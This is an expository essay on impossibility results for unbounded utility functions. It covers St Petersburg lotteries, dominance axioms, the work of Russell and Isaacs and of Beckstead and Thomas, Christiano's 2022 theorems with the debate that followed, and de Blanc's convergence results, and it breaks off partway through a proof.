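# Christiano's better impossibility result for unbounded utility functions

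## The St Petersburg lottery and the results known before 2022

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent gives every possible result of an option a number for how good it is, multiplies each number by the probability of that result, adds up the products, and chooses the option with the largest total. This works well as long as the numbers have an upper and a lower limit. Without an upper limit, one can construct gambles whose total is infinite, and conditions on preference that each look harmless start to contradict each other. In February 2022 Paul Christiano posted two proofs of such contradictions on LessWrong, an online forum. Philosophers, economists and statisticians had been proving related results for decades.

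### Outcomes, lotteries and utilities

An outcome is one complete way things could turn out, with no uncertainty left. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, possibly infinitely many, and a sure outcome also counts as a lottery. A mixture is the lottery that results from picking one of several lotteries at random, with given probabilities, and then playing it. For example, an equal mixture of a sure day at the beach and a coin flip between the beach and home gives the beach with probability 3/4 and home with probability 1/4. In the theory, this mixture is the same lottery as a single draw with those odds, because only the final probabilities of outcomes matter.

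In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from preferences among lotteries. They assumed that the agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness) and that its preferences are transitive. They also assumed independence, which means that if A is better than B, then A mixed with any third lottery is better than B mixed with that lottery in the same proportion. Finally, the Archimedean axiom rules out lotteries so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of them outweighs everything else. An agent who meets these conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility, as long as they have finite support, meaning that only finitely many outcomes have positive probability.

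An agent's utilities represent which gambles it would accept. Russell and Isaacs (2020) give an example in *Infinite Prospects*: if an even chance of a trip to the aquarium or a day at home is exactly as good as a trip to the park for sure, then the aquarium is twice as good as the park, measured from a baseline of staying home. Utilities are unbounded when there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each at least twice as far above a baseline as the one before.

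The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not determine how such an agent should rank lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. The independence axiom concerns mixtures of two lotteries, and mixing sure outcomes finitely many times produces only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, shows how much the axioms leave open with an example in which the outcomes are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with a utility equal to itself. All of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions hold, for infinite lotteries as well as finite ones, yet some infinite lotteries have utility 0, which is less than the utility of their worst prize. Ruling this out requires a further condition that relates the value of an infinite lottery to the values of its prizes. Most of the problems with unbounded utilities come from conditions of this sort.

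### The St Petersburg lottery

Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If heads comes on the first flip the player gets 2, on the second 4, on the third 8, and in general 2^n on flip n. The expected payoff is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Each further flip adds 1 to the expected value, so the sum grows past every finite number. But the prize is always finite and usually small. The player gets 4 or less three times in four, and more than 1,024 about once in a thousand games.

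In the original puzzle the prizes were sums of money. Anyone with unbounded utilities can rebuild the lottery from outcomes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, so replying that the second million is worth less to a person than the first doesn't solve the puzzle. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace this observation back at least to Karl Menger in 1934.

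### Savage's axiom P7 and the condition of Blackwell and Girshick

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. His first six axioms, P1 to P6, give expected utility for acts with finitely many outcomes, and P7 extends this result to all other acts. P7 requires that if act f is worse than every outcome act g might yield, then f is not better than g, and that if f is better than every such outcome, then f is not worse than g. Savage's axioms rule out unbounded utility. He originally thought they allowed it, and Fishburn recounts that the two of them discovered the mistake some years later, while working on a related theory.

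The proof builds a St Petersburg act. Suppose utility has no upper bound. Divide the states into events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and let f yield an outcome of utility at least 2^n on the nth event. Then f is better than every sure outcome, because capping its prizes at a high enough level gives an act with a larger expected utility than that outcome, and by P7 f is at least as good as the capped act. Now let g be the same as f but with a better prize on the first event. Since that event has probability 1/2, g is better than f. But f is better than every outcome g could yield, so by P7 f is at least as good as g, which is a contradiction. A mirror-image argument shows that utility also has a lower bound.

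Fishburn also proves a version for lotteries, using a weaker dominance condition that only compares lotteries with sure outcomes. It says that a lottery is never worse than an outcome if all the lottery's prizes are superior to that outcome. The proof uses a lottery whose prizes have utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on, at the St Petersburg probabilities. The first n prizes contribute at least n to the lottery's utility. The remaining prizes have a total probability of 1/2^n, and the lottery over them is no worse than some fixed outcome y. So the utility of the full lottery is at least n + u(y)/2^n for every large n, and no real number is that large. The proof assumes that every lottery has a real-valued utility, which relies on completeness and the Archimedean axiom.

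David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick, also in 1954, used a stronger condition on countable mixtures. If each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, and at least one with positive weight is strictly better, then the mixture of the first sequence must be strictly better than the mixture of the second with the same weights. Fishburn gives their theorem that this condition, together with completeness, transitivity and the Archimedean axiom, yields expected utility for every lottery over countably many outcomes. Utility must then be bounded, since otherwise a St Petersburg lottery would have no finite expected utility by which to rank it.

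Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, holds that the main fault in Savage's system is the requirement that the agent rank all acts, rather than dominance. He drops that requirement, keeps Savage's other postulates, and derives expected utility with an unbounded utility function for acts whose expected utility is finite. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, had already found axioms that allow some infinite lotteries without forcing utility to be bounded. Neither approach covers the St Petersburg lottery, so neither gives any guidance to an agent who is offered a ticket.

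### Equal odds, unequal value

The arguments about lotteries assume that a gamble is fully described by the probabilities of its outcomes. In their 2009 paper *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show that this assumption is harder to maintain when utility is unbounded. They work with random variables, which are payoffs that depend on the state of the world. Two variables can have the same distribution and still pay different amounts in the same state.

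In their example, someone flips a coin until it lands heads, on flip n, and flips a separate side coin once. The variable Z pays 2^n regardless of the side coin. X1 pays 2^(n+1) if the side coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails, and X2 does the reverse.

| Payoff | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | General n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2^n |
| X1 if the side coin lands heads, X2 if tails | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2^(n+1) |
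| X1 if the side coin lands tails, X2 if heads | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X1 + X2, either way | 6 | 10 | 18 | 2^(n+1) + 2 |

X1, X2 and Z are all St Petersburg lotteries, which pay 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. In every state, X1 and X2 together pay exactly 2 more than two copies of Z, so swapping one Z for X1 and the other for X2 brings a sure gain of 2. If only the distribution mattered, the agent would be indifferent to each swap, and therefore to both together. The agent must therefore strictly prefer X1 or X2 to Z, even though all three have the same distribution.

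The argument needs the values of the two swaps to add up. That premise comes from Bruno de Finetti's theory of coherent prices, in which an agent who accepts each of several trades must accept them all together. The premise causes no difficulty if the payoffs grow as 1, 2, 3 instead of doubling. The first variable then pays n, with expectation 2, and the other two pay either n + 1 or 1 depending on the side coin. Together, those two pay 2 more than the first in every state. If all three have the same value v, then v + v − v = 2, so v is 2, which is the correct expectation. With St Petersburg payoffs, the equation becomes v + v − 2v = 2, which no finite v solves.

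Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that the problem does not arise in Savage's theory, because P7 bounds utility and P1 to P6 alone cover only acts with finitely many outcomes. They would like a theory between Savage's and de Finetti's, but are not satisfied with the one candidate they describe. Russell and Isaacs grant that the result gives some reason to doubt the lottery framework, and mention that Christopher Meacham has used the same argument against completeness. They keep the framework because they have an independent reason to reject unbounded real-valued utilities. A defender of such utilities might use the example to resist any impossibility proof stated in terms of lotteries, including Christiano's, by denying that only final probabilities matter.

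### No fair price, and what that costs

Russell and Isaacs's independent reason starts with a character, Lin, who values money linearly and ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by their expectation. She also respects dominance, so she prefers one gamble to another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better. How much should she bid for a St Petersburg ticket with prizes in dollars?

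A shortened game that pays nothing if heads has not come up within n flips is worth exactly n dollars to Lin. The full ticket dominates this game, so it is worth more than n dollars, for every n. An infinite price would be too high, however. If Lin owned something worth more than any finite sum, such as a priceless artwork, keeping it would dominate trading it for the ticket, because the ticket is certain to pay only a finite sum. The ticket is thus better than every finite amount but worse than anything that beats every finite amount, and no sure outcome lies in between. This remains true even if utilities can be hyperreal or surreal numbers, since a sure outcome with any such utility would be strictly better or strictly worse than the ticket.

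This is awkward for theorists who want to assign a utility to every lottery, though Lin might not care. Russell and Isaacs argue that she should. Suppose Lin holds ticket A, and a stranger offers to swap it for ticket B, which runs on a different coin, and to add $100. The trip to make the swap costs $50, which the $100 would more than cover, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid out $16. Ticket A is worth more to her than $116, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever B had paid, because the payout was certain to be finite. By following her preferences at each step, she is certain to end up worse off than if she had stayed at home.

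If Lin predicted that she would change her mind, she would stay at home, but she also loses money in a variant where the stranger comes to her. He will tell her what A has paid, then let her swap it for B if she adds $100. She knows she will swap whatever she hears, because she will prefer an unplayed ticket to any finite result. Before the meeting, however, she prefers A minus $50 to B minus $100, so she pays $50 to prevent the meeting. She is paying to avoid information, even though she could meet him, keep A and save the $50.

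Russell and Isaacs trace both losses to a violation of what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if an agent would prefer one option whichever of countably many possibilities it learned was true, it should prefer that option before learning which is true. Lin would prefer B after learning any result for A, and would prefer A after learning any result for B, so the principle would require her to prefer each to the other now, which is impossible.

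For lotteries, the principle becomes Countable Independence, which is essentially Blackwell and Girshick's condition. A short argument shows that it conflicts with St Petersburg lotteries. Let X be a lottery that is better than each of its prizes. X is a mixture of its prizes and also, trivially, a mixture of infinitely many copies of X with the same weights. Each copy of X is better than the corresponding prize, so by Countable Independence X is better than X.

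Countable Independence therefore excludes any infinite sequence of lotteries that keep doubling in value over a baseline, as well as any infinite sequence in which each is infinitely better than the last. It does not by itself require bounded real utilities, because Russell and Isaacs do not assume the Archimedean axiom. For example, an agent for whom any chance of the aquarium, however small, takes priority over any chance of the park can satisfy it.

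Russell and Isaacs argue that the standard reasons for the ordinary, finite sure-thing principle are that violators choose dominated plans and pay to avoid information, so whoever accepts those reasons in finite cases should also accept them in Lin's case. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued that rationality does not require an agent to take its dominant options in infinite cases. One of their grounds is that when infinitely many plans are available, every plan may be dominated by another. That does not excuse Lin, who had a plan that nothing dominated. Their other ground is that an agent may choose rationally at each moment and still do badly over time. If that is a good defence, it works equally well for violations in finite cases, and so undermines orthodox decision theory.

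Russell and Isaacs nonetheless end in doubt, writing, "To be honest, we're not sure what to think." They discuss an imagined Methuselah who would trade a sure dollar for any nonzero chance of extra years of life, provided the extra life is long enough. His preferences are unbounded, but they seem fine to Russell and Isaacs, who find variants about saving large numbers of people from harm even more compelling.

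### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas reach the conflict without assuming expected utility. On your deathbed you receive a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with probability 0.999^50,000, which is less than one in 10^21, so you will almost certainly die that night.

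The whole series of trades looks like a disaster, even though each trade looked like an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas generalise this by showing that every theory of the value of gambles must have at least one of three unwelcome properties.

- **Recklessness:** for any finite payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however tiny, that probability of some larger finite payoff is better than the first payoff for sure.
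- **Timidity:** there are cases in which no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability, however strictly one defines "slight".
- **Non-transitivity:** some A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

One of these must hold because, if a theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight drop in probability. Finitely many such trades lead from a sure payoff to a gamble with any positive probability of paying out, however small. If preferences are transitive, this last gamble is better than the sure payoff, so the theory is reckless. An agent who maximises expected utility is reckless exactly when its utilities are unbounded above, and timid exactly when they have an upper bound.

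Bounded utilities avoid the devil's last trade but have serious drawbacks. Suppose the utility of 10^10 years of happy life is already very close to the upper bound, and an agent must choose between two coin flips. The first gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The agent may well choose the first, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years. If the total value of the world is bounded, how much it matters to help people here and now can also depend on how well things went long ago in remote galaxies.

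Ignoring very small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714, does no better. Beckstead and Thomas repair the proposal by using extreme outcomes on either side of a gamble only to break ties. But the repaired rule still has a probability threshold. Under this rule, a chance of creating 10^80 lives that is just below the threshold is no better than a chance of creating a single life that is just above it.

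Recklessness also causes problems, which Beckstead and Thomas show with a generalized St Petersburg lottery and two principles. Under outcome-outcome dominance, if A turns out at least as well as B no matter what happens, then A is at least as good as B. Under prospect-outcome dominance, if A is strictly better than each possible outcome of B, then A is strictly better than B. Take any payoff x0. Recklessness implies that there is a payoff x1 such that a 1/2 chance of x1 is better than x0 for sure, then a payoff x2 such that a 1/4 chance of x2 is better than x1 for sure, and in general a payoff xn such that a 1/2^n chance of xn is better than the previous payoff for sure. Let A be the gamble that gives each xn with probability 1/2^n, for n ≥ 1.

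Whatever happens, A does at least as well as a gamble that gives the same 1/2^n chance of xn and nothing otherwise. So A is at least as good as that gamble, which is better than getting the previous payoff for certain. This holds for every n, so A is better than every outcome it could have and therefore, by prospect-outcome dominance, better than itself.

Adopting a different attitude to risk does not block this argument, because the argument does not use expected utility. Treating A as incomparable with its own prizes does not help either, because recklessness, outcome-outcome dominance and transitivity together imply that A is better than each of them. Wakker's and Fishburn's approach to unbounded utility avoids the argument only by excluding gambles like A from the theory.

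## Christiano's first post, 2 February 2022, and the replies to it

Beckstead and Thomas argue from a chain of trades to recklessness, and from recklessness to a contradiction. Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) derives a contradiction from the trades in one step. He assumed that philosophers already knew the result, but he couldn't find it in a standard reference article and wanted something simple to link to.

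### The first theorem

Christiano shows that no "worse than" relation between lotteries can satisfy antisymmetry, unbounded utilities and a strict version of lottery-lottery dominance at once.

Antisymmetry means that two lotteries are never each worse than the other, so no lottery is worse than itself. The unbounded utilities assumption is that there are outcomes X1, X2, X4, X8, … above a baseline X0, each more than twice as good as the last. A coin flip between X0 and X2 is therefore better than X1 for sure, and so on. A coin flip between X0 and X1 is also better than X0. Strict dominance is a weaker form of Blackwell and Girshick's condition. It says that if every lottery in one sequence is worse than its counterpart in another, then a mixture of the first sequence is worse than the same mixture of the second.

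Now take the lottery

X∞ = 1/2 X0 + 1/4 X1 + 1/8 X2 + 1/16 X4 + …

and write it a second way:

X∞ = 1/2 (1/2 X0 + 1/2 X1) + 1/4 (1/2 X0 + 1/2 X2) + 1/8 (1/2 X0 + 1/2 X4) + …

Both lines describe the same lottery. In the second, X0 still has probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, and every other outcome keeps its old probability. But each bracket is better than the matching term in the first line. The table shows this for an agent whose utilities are 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on.

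| Probability | Prize in the first form | Utility | Coin flip in the second form | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | X0 | 0 | X0 or X1 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | X1 | 1 | X0 or X2 | 3/2 |
| 1/8 | X2 | 3 | X0 or X4 | 9/2 |
| 1/16 | X4 | 9 | X0 or X8 | 27/2 |

By dominance X∞ is worse than X∞, which antisymmetry forbids.

One reader objected that rearranging an infinite series is valid only if the series converges. The proof rearranges only the probabilities, which are positive and sum to 1, so their order makes no difference. The objection would apply to the utilities, which add up to infinity, but the proof never adds them up.

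The factor of two doesn't matter either. Christiano notes that "more than twice as good" could be "at least 0.00001% better". Let q be a probability less than 1, but as close to 1 as you like. Suppose that each outcome in the sequence is worse than a gamble that gives the next outcome with probability q and X0 otherwise. If a lottery gives X0 probability 1 − q, the next outcome (1 − q)q, the one after that (1 − q)q², and so on, the same regrouping works. With q = 0.999, each step is a trade like the first one the devil offers in Beckstead and Thomas's story.

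This is what Christiano means by arguing directly from "non-timidity". Beckstead and Thomas make the trades one after another and need transitivity to connect them, whereas Christiano makes them all at once, in different branches of one lottery. He therefore needs neither transitivity nor completeness, and he never assumes a utility function. But he needs a stronger dominance condition, which implies Beckstead and Thomas's prospect-outcome dominance for lotteries over countably many outcomes, because any lottery is also a mixture of copies of itself. At least one reader thought Christiano's condition too strong and fairly easy to deny.

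The outcomes in the sequence must keep getting better for the contradiction to arise. Christiano considers a weaker definition of unbounded utilities, under which for every n there is some outcome so good that a 1/n chance of it is better than X1. A single outcome can meet this definition for every n. For example, an agent could always prefer the higher probability of one supreme outcome and consider X1 only to break ties. Its preferences would satisfy both antisymmetry and dominance.

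### Prizes of both signs

One could escape the first theorem by declaring all infinitely good lotteries incomparable, which means giving up strict lottery-lottery dominance. Christiano finds this unsatisfying because an agent whose expectation is already infinite would then not care about an extra dollar in every possible world, or about doubling the probability of all the good worlds. His second theorem shows that the position is even worse for an agent who recognises both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad outcomes.

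This theorem replaces lottery-lottery dominance with a strict form of outcome-lottery dominance. Under this principle, if every lottery in a sequence is better than one fixed outcome, any mixture of them is also better than that outcome, and the same holds for "worse". The outcomes now alternate between good and bad, and each is more than twice as important as the one before. For example, their utilities could be 1, −3, 9, −27, ..., with X0 at 0, and the lottery could give them probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, ....

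If we pair the prizes from the start, the first pair is a gamble with a 2/3 chance of 1 and a 1/3 chance of −3, which has expected utility −1/3. The next pair is a gamble with a 2/3 chance of 9 and a 1/3 chance of −27, with expected utility −3. Every pair is worse than X0, so the whole lottery is worse than X0.

Suppose we now leave the first prize alone and pair the rest. The first prize is worth 1. A 2/3 chance of −3 with a 1/3 chance of 9 is worth 1, and a 2/3 chance of −27 with a 1/3 chance of 81 is worth 9. Every part is better than X0, so the whole lottery is better than X0. Calculating the expected utility directly fails because the running totals go 1/2, −1/4, 7/8, −13/16 and keep swinging more widely.

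Christiano adds that extending the real numbers, for example with hyperreals, doesn't help, because the conditions concern preferences, whatever kind of number represents them. An agent can escape this theorem by having utilities that are unbounded in only one direction, say for bad outcomes, though he doesn't find that very appealing. It can also refuse to trade good off against bad. For example, it could first minimise expected suffering, use expected pleasure only to break ties, and treat infinite expectations as incomparable. Both quantities can then be arbitrarily large, but no pleasure outweighs any suffering, so the alternating sequence can't be constructed.

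After posting, Christiano became more sympathetic to violations of dominance and added a third theorem with a different condition: if an agent is indifferent between an outcome and each lottery in a sequence, it is also indifferent between that outcome and any mixture of those lotteries. This condition conflicts with transitivity, intermediate mixtures (a gamble between a better and a worse lottery lies strictly between them) and an alternating sequence whose steps cancel exactly, such as 1, −2, 4, −8. Pairing the prizes from the start makes the lottery over this sequence exactly as good as X0. Setting the first prize aside and pairing the rest leaves an even gamble between X1 and something exactly as good as X0, and that gamble must be better than X0.

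### The Lifespan Dilemma

A commenter pointed out that this argument had already appeared on LessWrong, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009), which builds on an argument by Wei Dai. The trades resemble the devil's. You start with an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years, and otherwise die within the hour. A being called Omega offers to raise the lifespan to 10^(10^(10^10)) years and multiply your chance of survival by 0.999999, for a penny. Omega then makes more offers of the same kind for free. After about 2.3 billion trades, you have one chance in 10^1000 of an unimaginably long life, and you gladly pay a second penny to return to where you started. Yudkowsky admitted that the case confused him.

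Christiano answered that the dilemma, like the early part of Beckstead and Thomas's paper, appeals directly to the intuition against recklessness. His post is for people who have felt that intuition and decided to overrule it, and it shows that recklessness also commits them to breaking a dominance principle. The two arguments are distinct, because an agent with unbounded utilities can take all 2.3 billion trades, decline to pay the second penny, and still have consistent preferences over lotteries with finite support. Only lotteries with infinitely many prizes produce the inconsistency, so most of the replies focused on those.

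### Restricting the lotteries

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that most, perhaps all, of the problems come from utility functions that are not integrable with respect to the agent's probabilities. A utility function is integrable if the sum of probability times the absolute size of the utility is finite. An unbounded utility function can still be integrable if the extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. For example, if the prize of utility 2^n has probability 3/4^n, the expected utility is 3/2 + 3/4 + 3/8 + …, which is 3.

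An agent could therefore restrict its preferences to lotteries that pass. This set is closed under finite mixtures, which is all that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires of it. It is also closed under learning, because conditioning on an event of probability p can multiply the sum by at most 1/p. But it isn't closed under countable mixtures, since mixing sure outcomes at St Petersburg odds gives a lottery outside the set, and the agent never has to compare X∞ with anything. Garrabrant guessed, without checking, that some preferences on such a set would fit only an unbounded utility function. Wakker's and Fishburn's axioms suggest that he was right.

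Nate Soares, who ran the same institute, made a similar objection and at first said that Christiano hadn't listed closure under countable mixtures as an assumption. Christiano replied that he had stated a stronger assumption at the start, that preferences are defined over all probability distributions. Soares conceded that Christiano had stated the assumption but still didn't accept it.

David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, described the drawback of the restriction as a constraint on belief. An agent with unbounded utilities cannot always adopt the probabilities the evidence supports, as an agent with bounded utilities can. Its probabilities for extreme outcomes have to fall fast enough, and how fast depends on what it values.

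### The universal prior and de Blanc's theorem

Christiano replied to Garrabrant that a natural way of assigning probabilities breaks the constraint. A universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, gives positive probability to every computable hypothesis about the world, and more to those with shorter programs. For any computable, unbounded utility function, a short program can pick a target utility at random, at St Petersburg odds, and then search through outcomes until it finds one at least that good. This program is a St Petersburg lottery, and because the prior gives it positive probability, the agent's overall expected utility diverges.

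Christiano thought this might be equivalent to an earlier result by de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. De Blanc models the environment as an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has tried finitely many inputs, and it gives positive probability to every computable function that fits the results. These probabilities must have a positive computable function as a lower bound. De Blanc proves that for a computable utility function over outputs, the expected utility of an untried input converges if and only if the utility function is bounded.

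The proof needs no lottery inside any single hypothesis. De Blanc defines B(n) as the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs on the untried input, ignoring programs that never halt. Like the Busy Beaver numbers, B(n) is uncomputable and overtakes every computable function infinitely often. For each record-holding program, he builds a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has seen and then returns an output whose utility has an absolute value at least as large as the record. The floor prevents the probabilities of these hypotheses from shrinking faster than a computable rate, while the records grow faster than any computable rate. So for infinitely many hypotheses, probability times utility is at least 1 in absolute value, and a series with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

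An unfinished note, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, gives a more concrete case, for someone who values each additional happy life equally. For each positive integer m, one hypothesis is that a program has hard-coded everything you have observed so far and will next run one long, happy human life f(m) times, where f grows enormously fast. Your observations cannot count against these hypotheses, since each hypothesis includes them. Specifying m takes only about log m extra bits, so the prior probability falls roughly like 1/m while the value grows like f(m), and the sum of probability times value over all m diverges.

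*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends de Blanc's theorem to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, as in AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal AI agent. If the agent's utility depends on its perceptions and is computable and unbounded both above and below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this result. The agent could care about something other than its own perceptions, in which case the theorem doesn't apply, or it could consider fewer hypotheses. Its utility function could also be uncomputable. For example, if the agent valued a stream of perceptions by its complexity, utility would be unbounded, but every policy would have a finite expected utility. He suggests that the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function.

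Garrabrant had claimed only that unbounded utilities are fine when the probabilities make expected utilities converge. De Blanc's theorem doesn't contradict this, but it shows that a very broad class of priors doesn't meet that condition. Anyone who takes Garrabrant's approach therefore has to give up either the universal prior or computable utilities.

### Penalties for high stakes

Soares suggested that a better prior might include a "leverage penalty", which makes hypotheses less probable the more is at stake if they are true. The term comes from Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), and the reasoning behind it from the economist Robin Hanson. If a world contains N people, only a handful of them can be solely responsible for what happens to all N, so your prior probability of being one of them should be around 1/N. If value is proportional to the number of people affected, the N in the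 value cancels the N in the penalty, and the usual penalty for complexity is enough to make the sum converge.

In Yudkowsky's example of what goes wrong, a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10^100) for five dollars, and you reply that the prior probability of your having so much influence is one in a googolplex. Even if he tears open the sky to prove his powers, you can't believe him, because overcoming those odds would take about a googol bits of evidence, and it would always be more likely that your neurons had rearranged themselves to produce a false experience. By the same reasoning, you would have to reject a simple and well-confirmed physical theory if it implied that we could have a googolplex of descendants.

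Under Hanson's version of the penalty, the importance you give the stranger's offer depends on the strength of his evidence, not on how many lives he mentions. Yudkowsky found this state of mind odd, but he saw no better candidate than a prior that penalises both leverage and complexity.

Christiano thought the penalty didn't address his theorems, which are about the value of whole universes. It may well be unlikely that one person's decision affects a vast number of people. But if a universe can hold that many people whose fate depends on one decision, it can also hold that many people in ordinary situations, each making small decisions, and the total at stake is just as large. Soares agreed, and said that the penalty had been a guess about where the argument might fail and that his real objection was to countable mixtures.

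They also disagreed about whether it helps to call a lottery too improbable. Christiano argued that an agent who leaves X∞ out of its preferences has no view about it even in a thought experiment. He added that if you felt strongly that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, you would hardly stop worrying on hearing that B can never happen. Soares didn't see why doubting that long St Petersburg games are likely should stop him from considering them.

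Christiano claimed that his actual beliefs about how many happy people there will be already diverge like a St Petersburg lottery. If he is right, a theory that excludes divergent lotteries excludes the choices people really face. Soares said this argument moved him a little but didn't fully convince him, and he agreed that it was a crux.

### Finite support

Commenters on both of Christiano's posts proposed the simpler restriction of allowing only lotteries with finite support. This removes every lottery used in the proofs while keeping ordinary probability theory. One commenter noted that physics might already impose this restriction, if our future light cone can hold only a finite amount of information. But if there are only finitely many possible outcomes, one of them is the best, so utility is bounded anyway.

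The more interesting version allows infinitely many outcomes but only finitely many in any one decision. Christiano asks in what sense the other outcomes then exist. One answer might be that you could face infinitely many different decisions, each with a few possible results. But your parents' choices in raising you affected how you would act in all of those decisions, so your parents faced infinitely many possible outcomes. He concludes that giving up infinite lotteries means giving up the spirit of unbounded utilities, "or else going down an even stranger road".

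A defender of finite support answered that a person might have beliefs about only finitely many outcomes at a time, even if infinitely many are possible. Christiano said that he could list ways the universe might be without ever running out. The defender granted that this counted against finite support, and suggested treating a person's beliefs as a sequence of finite lotteries that adds possibilities as the person thinks of them. The theorems show that the probabilities in such a sequence can converge while its expected utility keeps oscillating.

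### Giving up lotteries

Christiano thinks the easiest way out is to give up unbounded utilities, though he grants that they describe what someone wants, which that person may not be free to reject. He recommends that people committed to unbounded utilities stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty and have no preferences over lotteries at all, which is more drastic than any restriction. He argues that nobody ever faces a lottery as a basic fact about the world, only uncertain states of affairs, and that a different theory could deal with preferences over those directly. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's example, in which payoffs with equal odds have unequal value, gives some independent support to the idea that probabilities leave something out.

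Christiano did not supply the new theory, and one reader who favours hyperreal utilities expected that no satisfactory one would be found. The closest thing to a candidate in the discussion was a theory based on sequences of finite lotteries, which would let an agent care about the order in which possibilities came to mind as well as their final probabilities. Christiano didn't find this particularly compelling. He wanted to know what in a person's state of knowledge would determine the sequence, and whether any preferences over such sequences were sensible.

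## The better result of 9 February 2022 and its two proofs

An agent can avoid the first post's main theorem by regarding all infinitely good lotteries as equally good. This violates strict lottery-lottery dominance, but some people with unbounded utilities may not mind. On 9 February 2022, a week after the first post, Christiano posted two more theorems whose dominance conditions such an agent can accept. He called the new post a slight improvement on his own argument and on Beckstead and Thomas's, for use when a discussion depends on the details.

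### The four conditions

Write A ≥ B for "A is at least as good as B". A > B, or "A is strictly better than B", means that A ≥ B but not B ≥ A. As before, Christiano doesn't assume a utility function, and he allows some lotteries to be incomparable. The first of the new theorems shows that no such relation over all lotteries satisfies these four conditions:

- **Unbounded utilities:** there are outcomes X1, X2, X4, X8, … and a baseline X0 such that X1 > X0, and each outcome in the sequence is no better than a coin flip between X0 and the next one.
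- **Intermediate mixtures:** if B > A, then any gamble between A and B that gives each a positive probability is strictly better than A and strictly worse than B.
- **Weak lottery-lottery dominance:** if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, then a mixture of the first sequence is at least as good as the same mixture of the second.
- **Transitivity:** if A ≥ B and B ≥ C, then A ≥ C.

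Christiano describes each outcome as more than twice as good as the one before it, but the proof also works if each is exactly twice as good.

Dominance in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* required a strict preference between the two mixtures, but the new condition allows a tie. To compensate, Christiano adds two assumptions, intermediate mixtures and transitivity, which the main theorem of the first post didn't need. Neither assumption involves mixing infinitely many lotteries.

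These assumptions are still weaker than Blackwell and Girshick's condition. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, splits that condition into weak lottery-lottery dominance and a separate clause about strict preference.

Christiano pointed out in a comment that allowing infinitely many possibilities and requiring strict preference are separate matters. An agent who accepts weak dominance for infinite mixtures and the ordinary independence axiom for mixtures of two lotteries must also accept Blackwell and Girshick's full condition. If one lottery in a sequence is strictly better than its counterpart and the others are at least as good as theirs, replacing the others with their counterparts cannot improve the mixture, by weak dominance. Replacing the remaining lottery then makes the mixture strictly worse, by independence. Christiano's theorem needs only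 a special case of independence, because its intermediate mixtures assumption compares a gamble between A and B only with A and B themselves.

### The first proof

The proof uses a lottery in which each prize is two thirds as likely as the one before, instead of half as likely:

X∞ = 1/3 X0 + 2/9 X1 + 4/27 X2 + 8/81 X4 + …

First replace X1 with X0. Since X1 is better than X0, weak dominance implies that this doesn't improve the lottery. X0 now has probability 5/9. Leave 1/9 of it alone and pair the rest with the later prizes:

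1/9 X0 + 8/27 (1/2 X0 + 1/2 X2) + 16/81 (1/2 X0 + 1/2 X4) + …

By unbounded utilities, the first bracket is at least as good as X1, the second is at least as good as X2, and so on. Replacing each bracket with that outcome gives a lottery that Christiano calls X2∞:

X2∞ = 1/9 X0 + 8/27 X1 + 16/81 X2 + 32/243 X4 + …

Neither replacement improved the lottery, so by transitivity X∞ ≥ X2∞. The table shows how the probabilities changed.

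| Outcome | Probability in X∞ | After replacing X1 with X0 | Probability in X2∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | 1/3 | 5/9 | 1/9 |
| X1 | 2/9 | 0 | 8/27 |
| X2 | 4/27 | 4/27 | 16/81 |
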